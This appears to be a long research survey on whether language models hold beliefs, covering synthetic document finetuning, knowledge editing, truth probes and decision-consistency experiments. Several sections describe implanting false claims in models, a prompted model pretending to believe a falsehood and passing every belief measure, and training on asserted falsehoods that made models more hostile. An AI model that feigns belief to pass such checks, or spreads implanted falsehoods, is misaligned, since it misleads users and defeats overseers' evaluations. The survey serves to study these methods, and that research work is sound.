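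Most claims outside the egregious grade passed, whether implanted by prompting or by fine-tuning. The prompted models' success is a problem for the test, because the same models often abandoned the claims under questioning. Ghosh's later persona experiment revealed a similar weakness. Still, the probes' readings contained some useful information. When Slocum and colleagues added the warning about false training, the prompted models' readings fell further than the fine-tuned models', just as their answers had.

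An implanted claim could fall on the "true" side of an ordinary probe's direction but still differ from real knowledge along another direction. To look for such a difference, the experimenters built adversarial probes. They implanted 20 false facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They also implanted 20 true facts, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognizing what the model had recently been trained on. They added 20 subjects without implanted facts, trained each probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects, and tested it on the remaining one.

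The adversarial probes detected all the egregious and subtle falsehoods, but missed every event from after the training data ended and three of the five from before. Subtle falsehoods, such as the one about Roman concrete, therefore tended to pass the ordinary probe and fail the adversarial one. The two tests used different models, and only the second involved implanting many facts at once, so the difference in results may not be entirely due to the probes. The probes could be expected to miss the most recent events, because the model had never learned what really happened and so had no true belief that conflicted with the implanted one.

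Slocum and colleagues point out that being able to distinguish an implanted claim from true ones doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. They broke one adversarial probe down into more interpretable features and found that it relied partly on features for conspiracy theories and false geography, as you would expect if the model represented the claims as false. But it also relied on features for whether something is normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web text did, so the probe may have detected a quirk of how another model wrote them. Fine-tuned models also often named the implanted claim when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs.

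If an adversarial probe fails to detect an implanted fact, that does not prove the model believes it either. These probes were linear and read a single layer of a fairly small model. A more complex classifier, or one trained on more subjects, might still find a difference.

### Believing or pretending

An independent replication raised a more basic objection to Wang and colleagues' four measures. The replicator fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents in which honey spoils quickly because it contains so much sugar. (Honey keeps very well, partly because of the sugar.) The training worked about as well as it had for Wang and colleagues' egregious claims. The replicator then took the model without this fine-tuning and gave it a system prompt telling it to pretend the claim was true and to answer every question accordingly. This model scored 100% on all four measures. It stayed at or near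 100% even when the prompt added that the model had just learned something false, or included the true account.

The replicator concluded that the measures cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is pretending to believe it. This matters because a training method could teach a model to pretend without anyone intending it, and the measures would not reveal this. The risk remains even if one considers the prompt unfair on the grounds that any test fails when somebody deliberately sets out to fool it.

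Slocum and colleagues tried a similar prompt and got a different result. Their pretending model also did well on open questions and two-way choices, but its agreement dropped when they told it to scrutinize its own reasoning. Both experiments used the same version of Llama, so the wording of the prompts may explain the difference. The conflicting results suggest that a model can keep agreeing when told to doubt and still be pretending.

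A better test is to give the model a reason to stop pretending. Developers train models to avoid harming people, so a model that is only playing along should stop when a false answer would hurt someone. The replicator implanted the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, then asked questions as a user who was about to drink some. No version of the model went along with the claim more than about 20% of the time. But the fine-tuned model had not learned this claim well, perhaps because some of the training documents contradicted it. Slocum and colleagues had clearer results when they put models in situations where the false answer would cause harm. For subtle falsehoods and claims about events before the end of the training data, the pretending model backed away much more than the fine-tuned model did.

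*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tested another form of role-play by training the model on documents that described Qwen3 as believing a false claim, rather than documents that presented the claim as true. The model then acted on the claim moderately when doing so was harmless, and much less when it could hurt the user. Some of what looks like belief in a fine-tuned model may therefore be the model playing a character who holds the belief. It's hard to know how far this applies to the cake, because documents about baking don't mention what Qwen or Llama believes.

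### Documents labeled as false

The most direct evidence against pretending comes from training a model to pretend. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which its instructions presented a set of false facts, labeled them as false, and told it to pretend they were true. When they removed the instructions after training and asked the usual questions, the model no longer affirmed the claims. Ordinary synthetic document finetuning has a different result, so it is less likely to work by teaching models to pretend.

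Warnings without any instruction to pretend had surprisingly little effect. The experimenters put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. In other versions, they listed the specific falsehoods or labeled the document as a fake from "Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but made little or no difference to the others, even though the models easily identified such documents as untrustworthy when asked. Changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents seemed also had no strong effect.

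Velleman thought that a belief must be regulated for truth. These results count against the idea that training regulates a model's claims in this way. A reader who notices that a page is labeled as fake has a reason to discount it. The models could identify that reason when asked, but training did not use it and just made the text more probable.

Earlier training did provide some protection. Before implanting each claim, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the original model gave the false answer relative to the true one. This measure accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in how well different claims took hold. Egregious claims also required more documents, and more varied ones. When training used 2,000 documents repeated many times instead of 40,000 different ones, agreement with the claim about "ignore" comments fell from 80% to 50%, while agreement with more plausible claims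 hardly changed. A new claim is therefore harder to implant when it conflicts with a great deal of earlier text. This is a weak form of regulation for truth, and it depends on how accurate the earlier text was.

### Ordinary knowledge as the yardstick

Belief depth measures how closely an implanted claim resembles a fact the model learned in pre-training. A high score therefore establishes belief only if the model believes those facts. Someone who thinks Llama merely stores "350°F" as a likely continuation can accept every result and conclude that Llama now stores "450°F" in the same way.

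This objection is strongest against the probes, which test almost nothing except resemblance, and weaker against the tests of generality. If a model programs an oven for 450°F and raises its estimate of repair costs accordingly, it has used the claim in two different tasks, regardless of whether its other knowledge counts as belief. The comparison is also more informative when a claim fails. Models often dropped a prompted claim after a single instruction to doubt it, so they did not hold it the way they hold ordinary facts, whether or not those are beliefs. The fine-tuned cake claim is harder to classify, because it survived a long chain of reasoning in Qwen but belongs to the grade of falsehoods that Llama was most likely to recognize when asked what was wrong with a text.

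## Whether a changed fact spreads to related facts and to behavior

Philosophers expected beliefs to spread to related matters, as the cake story spread to maintenance costs, long before anyone could edit a language model. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stephen Stich compared beliefs with other states that store information, such as whatever the brain uses to apply the rules of English grammar. Suppose you believe that if English has a certain rule, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken, and suppose your brain does use that rule whenever you understand a sentence. You still won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule can't combine with your beliefs. If you came to *believe* that English has the rule, you would easily draw the conclusion. Stich held that beliefs can combine with almost any other belief in inference, while subdoxastic states, those below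 the level of belief, feed only a few special processes. (He also expected beliefs to be accessible to consciousness, which tests on edited models don't address.)

Gareth Evans proposed a related condition, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under this constraint, anyone who can think that the hut is closed and that the road is icy must also be able to think that the road is closed and that the hut is icy, whether or not she accepts those thoughts. Language models meet the constraint at least on the surface, since they can process any such combination of words. Experiments have therefore mostly tested something closer to Stich's condition. Evans also held that a belief can serve many purposes. A rat that has learned to avoid a poisoned food has a state that serves only to keep it away from the food, but a person who believes that the food is poisonous can avoid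 it, warn a friend or murder a neighbor with it.

### If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome

If an experimenter changes a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, some of its other answers should change too and some should stay the same. For some questions, there is no clear right answer.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the tower in? | France | Italy |
| Does Rome have a 330-meter tower? | No | Yes |
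| What is the tallest structure in Paris? | The Eiffel Tower | Something else |
| How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | 330 meters | 330 meters |
| Which currency do visitors pay in? | Euros | Euros |
| Where is the Louvre? | Paris | Paris |
| Did the tower open for the 1889 fair in Paris? | Yes | Unsettled |
| Is it a symbol of Italian culture? | No | Unsettled |

The unsettled answers depend on how the tower got to Rome. If engineers moved it last year, it still opened for the fair in Paris and is hardly a symbol of Italy yet. If it has always stood in Rome, both answers probably change. The edit doesn't specify which happened. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) uses the same example to explain how to rate an edited model's passages, and gives the top score for consistency to one that calls the tower a symbol of Italian culture. That passage fits the new fact, but it also assumes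 that the tower has always stood in Rome.

### Early tests of edited models

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, took their criteria from the philosophers Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak, who think that a belief must be able to recombine with other information and with different motives. They tested models with about 100 million weights, tiny by current standards. When the models correctly accepted a fact, such as that a viper is a vertebrate, they also got its consequence right, such as that a viper has a brain, 86% of the time. A model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but the models followed this kind of rule only 17% of the time.

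Hase and colleagues then changed the models' answers one at a time and recorded which other answers changed. In one set of 8,642 claims, changing a single answer altered more than 1,100 others on average. When they inspected parts of the resulting networks of claims, they could see no reason why some claims were connected and others were not. Spread is therefore evidence of integration only if it changes the claims it should and no others.

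In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether editing one fact changes the facts that follow from it and leaves other facts the same. One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then list Prince among Carminowe's siblings, and it should name Carminowe as a brother even when the question calls Prince by his full name, Prince Roger Nelson. It should still name Tyka Nelson as his sister and give the same answer as before about who his mother is.

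Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Three editing methods still averaged only 38–66% accuracy on questions about an edit's consequences, depending on the model and the set of facts. The edits nearly always carried over to a second name for the same person, but could fail almost completely to carry over to other consequences. After edits to facts about popular subjects in GPT-J, one method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), got only 5.5% of the logical consequences right. When the models failed, they usually gave a new wrong answer, or one such as "unknown", rather than their old answer.

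Cohen and colleagues got the best results with a much simpler method. They left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. GPT-3 averaged 78–90% on the three parts of the benchmark this way, so the models could evidently work out many of the consequences of a new fact when it was in the context. But "Imagine that" introduces a supposition, and people also reason from suppositions they don't believe. A high score on RippleEdits therefore shows that a model can use a claim in inference, which belief requires, but not that it believes the claim.

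*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister in place of Boris Johnson, the model's answer about who the prime minister is married to should change too. Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of these multi-step questions correctly. After editing with ROME, it could state 88.3% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the multi-step questions correctly, even though a correct answer to any one of three versions of a question counted as a success. Prompting it to write out its reasoning raised this to 19.9%, about half its score before the edits.

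This happens partly because these methods change associations in only one direction. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME, reports that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both requires two edits. In the Eiffel Tower example, a model edited to place the tower in Rome could still leave it out when asked what is in Rome.

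### When nobody knows the right revision

Three years after the first study, Hase and new collaborators argued in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) that many of these tests have no well-defined right answers. In one of the paper's examples, a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are from the same country. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and philosophers have no agreed way to decide which possibility is closest to the actual world. It is even less clear what else would be true if the moon were made of cheese, such as whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and NASA called it rock.

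Even when probability theory gives an answer, that answer depends on what the believer already thinks, and nobody who edits a model has a full list of its background beliefs. Edits also lack context. An editing method might supply the start of a sentence about where the Space Needle is and the new ending "London", but not who made the claim or why, which a person could ask. Hase and colleagues add that a few steps of training on the new ending closely resemble ordinary next-word training, and they see little reason to expect this to trigger whatever ability a model has to revise its beliefs.

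This objection is a good reason to leave questions such as the one about Italian culture out of a test, but a model that puts the tower in Rome and Rome in Italy is still inconsistent if it leaves the tower in France. Hase and colleagues also avoided the problem of unclear right answers by training a language model from scratch on sentences about a partly invented world, in which, for example, people who attended a certain architecture school were likely to become architects. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences, so that after each edit they could calculate exactly how probable every related claim should be. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from these values, so unclear right answers are not the whole reason edits spread badly.

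### What newer editing methods achieve

Newer methods do better, but many still fail to update related facts and disturb facts that should stay the same. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editors on GPT-J, including AlphaEdit, which did poorly with the cake story. On average, the editors updated 63% of the facts that should have changed and disturbed 65% of those that should have stayed the same. The damage was worse where the facts to be preserved were close together in the model's activations. Huang and colleagues' own method, which plans the changes to related facts jointly and abandons edits that look too risky, improved both measures by at least 7%.

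*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives the best explanation so far of why models can state an edited fact without using it. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that Lena Hart is now a Japanese citizen. The model says so when asked, but if it has to name her country's head of state without reasoning in writing, it often names the head of state of her old country or just answers "Japan". After ordinary fine-tuning, each of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights answered only 30% of 213 such questions correctly.

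Shi found that the model begins the second step of the inference in the middle layers, using its activations for the phrase "the country she is a citizen of." Those activations need to represent Japan by then, but fine-tuning mostly leaves them representing the old country and teaches the model to produce the word "Japan" near the end of the computation. To check this, Shi replaced them with the activations the original model computes when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. In one model, this raised every fine-tuned version's accuracy on sentence-completion questions from 21–28% to 54–55%. The models could already make the second step and only lacked the right input.

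Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, therefore adds a term to the training loss:

read loss = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here *h* is the edited model's list of activations at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and *e* is the original model's list when it reads "Japan" in "This is about Japan". The loss is zero when the two lists match. Another term keeps the activations for a few other people's countries unchanged. With LEGIBLE, the edited model answered 62–71% of the two-step questions correctly, without training on any of them.

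By Stich's standard, a fact that a model can state but not combine with others is not much of a belief, and Shi's method clearly brings such a fact closer to being one. But the unedited models scored only 51–54% on the same questions about facts they had learned in pre-training, so either the test is too strict or much of a model's ordinary knowledge is poorly integrated. The test is probably somewhat too strict, because it forbids written reasoning, which Stich's condition allows. LEGIBLE still changed 34–54% of the correct answers, depending on the model, about other subjects of the same kind, such as other people's citizenship.

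### Implanted stories and their neighbors

Synthetic document finetuning uses thousands of documents, so a claim has many more chances to connect with others than in knowledge editing, which usually changes a single sentence. One experiment used truth probes to look for these connections in two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. The experimenter implanted the cake story, the discovery of a new dwarf planet, and the claim that mathematical results depend on where you are. For each story, a language model wrote 20 claims that the story should make more likely without proving them. For example, if astronomers had discovered a dwarf planet in 2024, schools would be more likely to have updated their science lessons by 2025. The table gives the probes' average probabilities before and after training.

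| Story | 3B: implanted claim | 3B: related claims | 8B: implanted claim | 8B: related claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| Dwarf planet | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
| Mathematics | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 |

In the smaller model, all three stories spread to related claims, but the readings for unrelated claims also changed. In the larger model, the readings for unrelated claims mostly stayed the same, but only the mathematics story clearly spread to related claims. This looks more like a trade-off between spread and precision than good integration in either model.

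Training on the false stories also narrowed the gap between readings for true and false statements in general. In the larger model, the average reading for plainly true statements was 0.88 above the average for plainly false ones before training, and 0.67 to 0.78 above it afterward. Training on airline dialogues or ordinary assistant conversations didn't reduce the gap, but training on correct mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, about as much as the false stories did. The cause may just be training on unusual material, though the experimenter concluded that it was false facts in particular.

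Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, describe similar damage, which they call reality drift. A model trained on synthetic documents about invented companies and people may start to treat other invented things as real. After ordinary synthetic document finetuning, the probability Qwen3-14B gave to Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, being real rose from 3% to 53%. For Harry Potter, the probability rose from 1% to 55%.

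Nutter and colleagues suspected that the damage came from training on a finished assistant. They trained the base model on the documents, recorded how its weights changed, and added those changes to the assistant's weights, a method they call grafting. With five false facts, agreement with the implanted claims reached 82% after grafting, compared with 93% after ordinary finetuning. Grafting avoided 73% of the drift on made-up names and nearly all the loss of general ability.

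A model that has become more likely to treat invented things as real may affirm the consequences of an implanted story without inferring them from it. Tests of whether a changed fact spreads therefore need unrelated fictions as controls, as well as unrelated facts.

### From claims to behavior

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) found that training a model on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed its answers to directly related questions, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its performance on later tasks. Training on conversations with a liberal or conservative slant had a weaker effect on answers to questions further from politics, but it did influence the model's behavior on a separate test of gender bias.

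In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much wider spread from very little data. They used Aaron Beck's theory, the basis of cognitive behavioral therapy, that a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes how a person reacts to events, what she remembers and how she explains failure. They trained ten models, each on 343 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. GPT-4o wrote each reaction from the standpoint of one of six core beliefs, nearly always without naming the belief.

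Wu and colleagues then gave the models 96 situations with six possible replies each, one for each core belief. On types of question not covered in training, such as how to cope or why something happened, models chose the reply that fit the trained belief 31–41% of the time, compared with 17% expected by chance. Training on neutral reactions didn't have this effect, and a general shift toward negative or positive replies couldn't fully explain it.

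The training also affected answers to factual questions. Models trained on reactions from an "incapable" speaker had about as much factual knowledge as those trained on reactions from a "capable" one. But when "I don't know" was an option, the "incapable" models chose it about three to six times as often on questions that both could answer correctly. Beck's theory predicts this, and Wu and colleagues predicted it before testing it.

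This is good evidence that training on one kind of response can spread to others in a meaningful direction, but weaker evidence of a belief that interacts with particular circumstances. When Wu and colleagues subtracted each reply's score under a neutral prompt from its score in the described situation, the effect in one Llama model shrank to 6 percentage points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. The models seem to have acquired a fairly constant tendency to sound and act like a certain sort of person. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether contrary evidence would change this tendency.

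### Asserting a falsehood while representing the truth

In *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues reported a kind of behavioral change that does not show belief. They picked 12 recent facts that Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred to their false alternatives and produced two sets of false training answers for each. They generated one set by telling a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, and the other by describing a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before training, so Qwen saw only questions and answers.

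After training, all the models asserted the falsehoods. To measure how far the truth survived inside them, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a truth probe:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated text

A large positive value means the probe still ranks the original truth well above the implanted falsehood, and a value of zero or less means it doesn't.

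They then asked the models unrelated questions and counted harmful or hostile answers. Among models trained on the first set of answers, those that retained more of the truth gave more harmful or hostile answers, with a correlation of 0.96 on one group of questions and 0.77 on another. Models trained on the coherent stories retained less of the truth, and they gave fewer harmful answers for 11 of the 12 facts.

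Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the harmful behavior comes from the conflict between what a model asserts and what it still represents as true. The first set of answers may instead have taught the model to play a dishonest character, who also behaves badly elsewhere. This would produce the same correlation, because a model could learn to be dishonest only where it could still recognize the truth. The measure also depends on whether the probe detects what the model takes to be true, and earlier persona experiments give some reason to doubt that it does.

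### Why the behavioral results disagree

These studies measured different things as behavior. A belief affects an action only if it bears on something the believer is trying to do. In Slocum and colleagues' study, code for an oven needed a temperature, so the implanted claim about cakes had an obvious use. A model could accept every fact in a set of documents about factory farming and still have no reason to change how it does a task, unless it also wanted to reduce animal suffering. In such a case, unchanged behavior doesn't show that the belief is missing.

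The form of the training matters too. Training on documents teaches a model about the world, while training on conversations also changes how the Assistant responds, which can affect almost any later task. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of form by presenting the same sentences in different ways. One Llama model shifted toward the trained belief by 22 percentage points when the sentences were its own replies, 17 when they were another person's thoughts, and 11 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet.

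Nutter and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary synthetic document finetuning may also exaggerate the spread to behavior. Both ordinary finetuning and grafting made Llama 3.3 70B treat things invented in the documents as real at least 95% of the time. But on a 100-point scale of how strongly the model showed the behavior the documents described, such as promoting itself, ordinary finetuning raised the score from 27 to 75, while grafting raised it only to 43. Further training on conversations nearly closed this gap in behavior.

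*Knowingly Wrong* doesn't really conflict with the other studies, because the behavior it measured doesn't follow from the implanted claims. A false claim about a news event gives nobody a reason to be hostile to a stranger. If a model with an implanted claim behaves differently everywhere, the training has probably damaged the model or changed its character. A model that has integrated the claim should behave differently on tasks where the claim matters and the same as before on similar tasks where it doesn't.

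## Predicting sixteen answers from one degree of belief

A test of whether a model uses its beliefs has to establish what the model is trying to achieve. In an experiment from September 2026, Smolin and Wilder wrote the goal into the prompt. They gave models the same case many times and changed only the question. For example, they asked how likely a patient was to have kidney disease, whether a doctor should test him for it, and whether a bet on it at two to one was worth taking. If a model acts on a degree of belief about the patient, one number per patient should be enough to predict all its answers.

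People infer each other's beliefs in a similar way. If a friend takes an umbrella but turns down an even bet on rain, she probably thinks the chance of rain is substantial but below half. You could then guess roughly what percentage she would give if you asked her.

### Kidneys, werewolves and survey questions

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases from each of three domains. The medical cases were short profiles of people from a US health survey, and the question was whether each person had chronic kidney disease. One profile described a 70-year-old man of normal weight with no diabetes, high blood pressure or heart disease.

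The second domain was Werewolf, a party game in which players with secret roles try to vote out the werewolves among them. The cases came from games between frontier models. The model under test saw only what one honest player could see and had to judge whether another player was a werewolf. In one case, only one player has spoken since the game began, and the question is about Jamie, who has said nothing.

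In the last domain, the model had to predict the results of social science experiments. For example, one group read a news item about rising share prices and another read about Verizon's phone network. Both groups then rated how well blue-collar workers had done over the past year, and the model had to judge whether the first group's average rating was higher.

Each case had 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as one of five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for a decision given a probability threshold, the terms of a bet, or the costs of the two possible mistakes.

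The nine models ranged from Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has about 4 billion weights, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The others were two larger Gemma models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Smolin and Wilder kept only cases where they could read all 16 answers, which excluded 37% of Llama's Werewolf cases but very few of the strongest models' cases.

### From a degree of belief to a choice

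Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number *z*. It lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief that the event is true. For each yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β·logit(z), with β > 0

Here *a* = 1 means the model acts, for example by recommending a test, and logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(z / (1 − z)). Each prompt has its own α, which makes acting more or less likely at every value of *z*, and its own β, which sets how strongly the choice depends on *z*.

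The slope β has to be positive because testing a patient makes more sense the more likely he is to be ill. The restriction also prevents *z* from merely encoding the answers. Without it, the digits of a number such as 0.1011 could record that a model answered yes, no, yes and yes to four prompts, and a lookup rule could recover every answer from that number even though it had nothing to do with kidneys.

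The decision threshold is the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to act or not. A probability of one half has a logit of zero, so at the threshold

α + β·logit(z) = 0, which gives logit(z) = −α/β

Suppose the threshold is one third and *z* is 0.4. The model acts 64% of the time with a slope of 2 and 95% of the time with a slope of 10. A steep slope therefore means the model follows a nearly fixed rule.

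Smolin and Wilder matched the prompts so that different wordings required the same threshold. Three of these prompts work out as follows for a patient with *z* = 0.4.

| Instruction | Act when | At z = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% | z ≥ 1/3 | 0.4 is above the threshold |
| Accept a bet that gains 2 points if he has the disease and loses 1 if he doesn't | 2z − (1 − z) ≥ 0 | Expected gain of 0.2 points |
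| Missing the disease costs twice as much as a needless test | 2z ≥ 1 − z | Expected cost of 0.8 without screening, 0.6 with it |

The last two conditions both simplify to *z* ≥ 1/3, so when this holds, a model that maximizes its average result should act in all three cases. In general, if the bet gains *r* points or the penalty for a miss is *r* times as large, the threshold is 1/(*r* + 1). The prompts used *r* = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

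### How well one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder estimated α, β and the other parameters for each model and domain, then tested them on the fifth of the cases they had set aside. For each case, they inferred *z* from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest. They predicted all 13 decisions from the three likelihood reports and, in a separate test, the reports from the decisions. To put *z* on a probability scale, they assumed that the number a model states equals *z* on average, with some scatter.

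For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general capability.

Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference to the predictions. It should have improved them if a model's statements had depended on one quantity and its decisions on another. Replacing the logit formula with more flexible curves didn't help either.

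In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted kinds of decision that they had not used to estimate the parameters. They replaced the separate parameters for each prompt with a single pair and put in the threshold that the prompt called for, τ:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β·[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

They estimated α and β from two of the three wordings and predicted decisions under the third. They did the same with the three domains, and then changed wording and domain together. Predictions for the most capable models still ranked decisions almost perfectly and explained about 60–80% of the variation, but those for weaker models became much less accurate. For example, values estimated from a strong model's decisions about patients predicted which bets it would take on werewolves. The success with strong models is the best evidence in the study, because the formula leaves little room for adjustment.

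For the best models, a single stated probability predicted almost as well as all the other answers combined, with more than 90% of their improvement over guessing. If the other answers combined ranked cases correctly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, the stated probability alone would do so at least 86% of the time.

Weaker models were less consistent between wordings. They often required a higher degree of belief when acting meant accepting a bet. For example, a model might give an event a 60% chance but refuse to bet on it at two to one. Refusing would give up an average gain of 0.8 points, though a person who disliked risk might also refuse. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the thresholds in its instructions, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B.

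Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief but do not hold them as probabilities, just as someone can rank ten parcels by weight without being able to give any of their weights in kilograms. In Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a speaker responds to a listener's objection to the word "beliefs" by pointing out that people's reported beliefs also depend on how researchers ask for them. Smolin and Wilder's suggestion is a fair defense of the weaker models, but it lowers the standard for belief, since it requires only that a system's answers rise and fall together.

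### Two runs, two degrees of belief

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so it may reason differently about the same patient on different runs. To measure how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases from each domain and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five passages of reasoning about each case. They then had the models continue each passage five times, giving a probability each time.

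Answers that followed the same passage were noticeably closer together. About half of the variation among a model's answers to one case depended on which passage came before them. For the 70-year-old man, one passage might dwell on his age and lead to answers around 25%, while another might dwell on his normal weight and lead to answers around 12%. (This "half" concerns only differences within a case. It leaves out the differences between one patient and another.)

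Smolin and Wilder then wrote 20 passages per case and followed each with all 16 prompts. An observer who inferred *z* from answers on one run could usually predict answers on another run of the same case fairly well. Inferring *z* from answers on the same run generally worked better, sometimes much better.

If two runs give a patient probabilities of 12% and 25%, the model may still be consistent within each run. The main experiment probably understates that consistency, because each prompt asked for new reasoning. The result also bears on whether beliefs belong to the model itself or to a single running conversation. The branching experiment suggests that both matter, since the weights make a range of beliefs about a patient likely and each run settles somewhere within it.

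The answers might also be consistent because they all rely on a verdict written in the passage. Smolin and Wilder did not ask for a number in the passages, but a passage could still end by calling the disease unlikely, and later answers might just translate that word into a percentage or a decision. In that case, the experiment doesn't show that the model also had a lasting internal state.

### What a stated probability leaves out

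Smolin and Wilder told the models what was at stake. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study that Wilder also worked on, made no assumptions about what a model wants. It examined whether the probability a model states contains everything that its decisions reveal about the facts.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses 40 of them and clears the rest. If 30% reflects all the model's information about each patient, the disease should be equally common in both groups. If 45% of the diagnosed patients and 20% of the cleared ones have it, the decisions contain information that the stated probability left out.

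Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. The models could diagnose a patient, clear them or decline to decide. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test, but the failures were small on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek. Adding their decisions to their stated probabilities reduced the error in predicting who was ill by 5–6%, compared with 15% for Llama.

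They also checked whether decisions moved steadily toward those that suit a sick patient as the stated probability rose. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were borderline, and Llama failed on fever. A model that meets both conditions behaves exactly like some nearly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities. This doesn't prove that the model believes them, because a clever enough deceiver could also pass.

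The failures on the first condition are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's results. Two slightly unreliable thermometers give a better estimate together than either does alone, even though both respond to the same temperature. Similarly, a decision could add information to a stated probability because both are imperfect readings of one degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder checked this by using all 16 answers to estimate *z*. After they accounted for *z*, the decisions of highly capable models added little information about the true outcome, with an average violation below 5% on their measure.

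### Betting against a stated forecast

Another study seems to contradict Smolin and Wilder more directly. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) measured seven older models' confidence about questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have at least $100 billion of revenue in 2027. In a separate prompt, they gave the model $100 and a market price, 0.454 for "yes" on this question, and asked it to bet in line with its own estimate. A model whose probability estimate is above the price should bet on "yes".

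Each model bet on the side favored by its measured confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT-4o models bet on the other side more than half the time. Lack of betting skill doesn't explain most of this, since six of the seven models always chose the right side when the market was about a fair coin.

Pal and colleagues found weaker inconsistencies elsewhere. When models could look up answers to trivia questions, they tended to search more when their confidence was low, but for some models and measures there was almost no relation. When a user told them that an answer was wrong, most models were somewhat more likely to defend it if they had been confident in it. GPT-4o did this well, scoring 0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. Yet GPT-4o was poor at betting on its confidence, so acting on one's confidence doesn't seem to be a single ability.

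Differences between the studies could explain their conflicting results. Smolin and Wilder included newer and stronger models, and consistency rose with capability in their study. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Pal and colleagues found that well-calibrated models (those whose confidence matches how often they are right) were not reliably more consistent. The studies also score bets differently. Smolin and Wilder's main test lets each prompt have its own threshold, so a model that is cautious about all bets can still be predictable, while Pal and colleagues would count some of its bets as mistakes. However, the strongest models also did well on Smolin and Wilder's transfer test, which is stricter about thresholds.

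The market price is another possible cause, because it gives the model information it lacked when it stated its confidence, but it can't easily explain bets on the wrong side. A model that starts at 0.7 and moves partway toward a price of 0.454 may end up at 0.55, which is still above the price and so still a reason to bet on "yes". Random variation between runs could reverse some bets, especially when confidence is close to the price, but it shouldn't reverse most of them.

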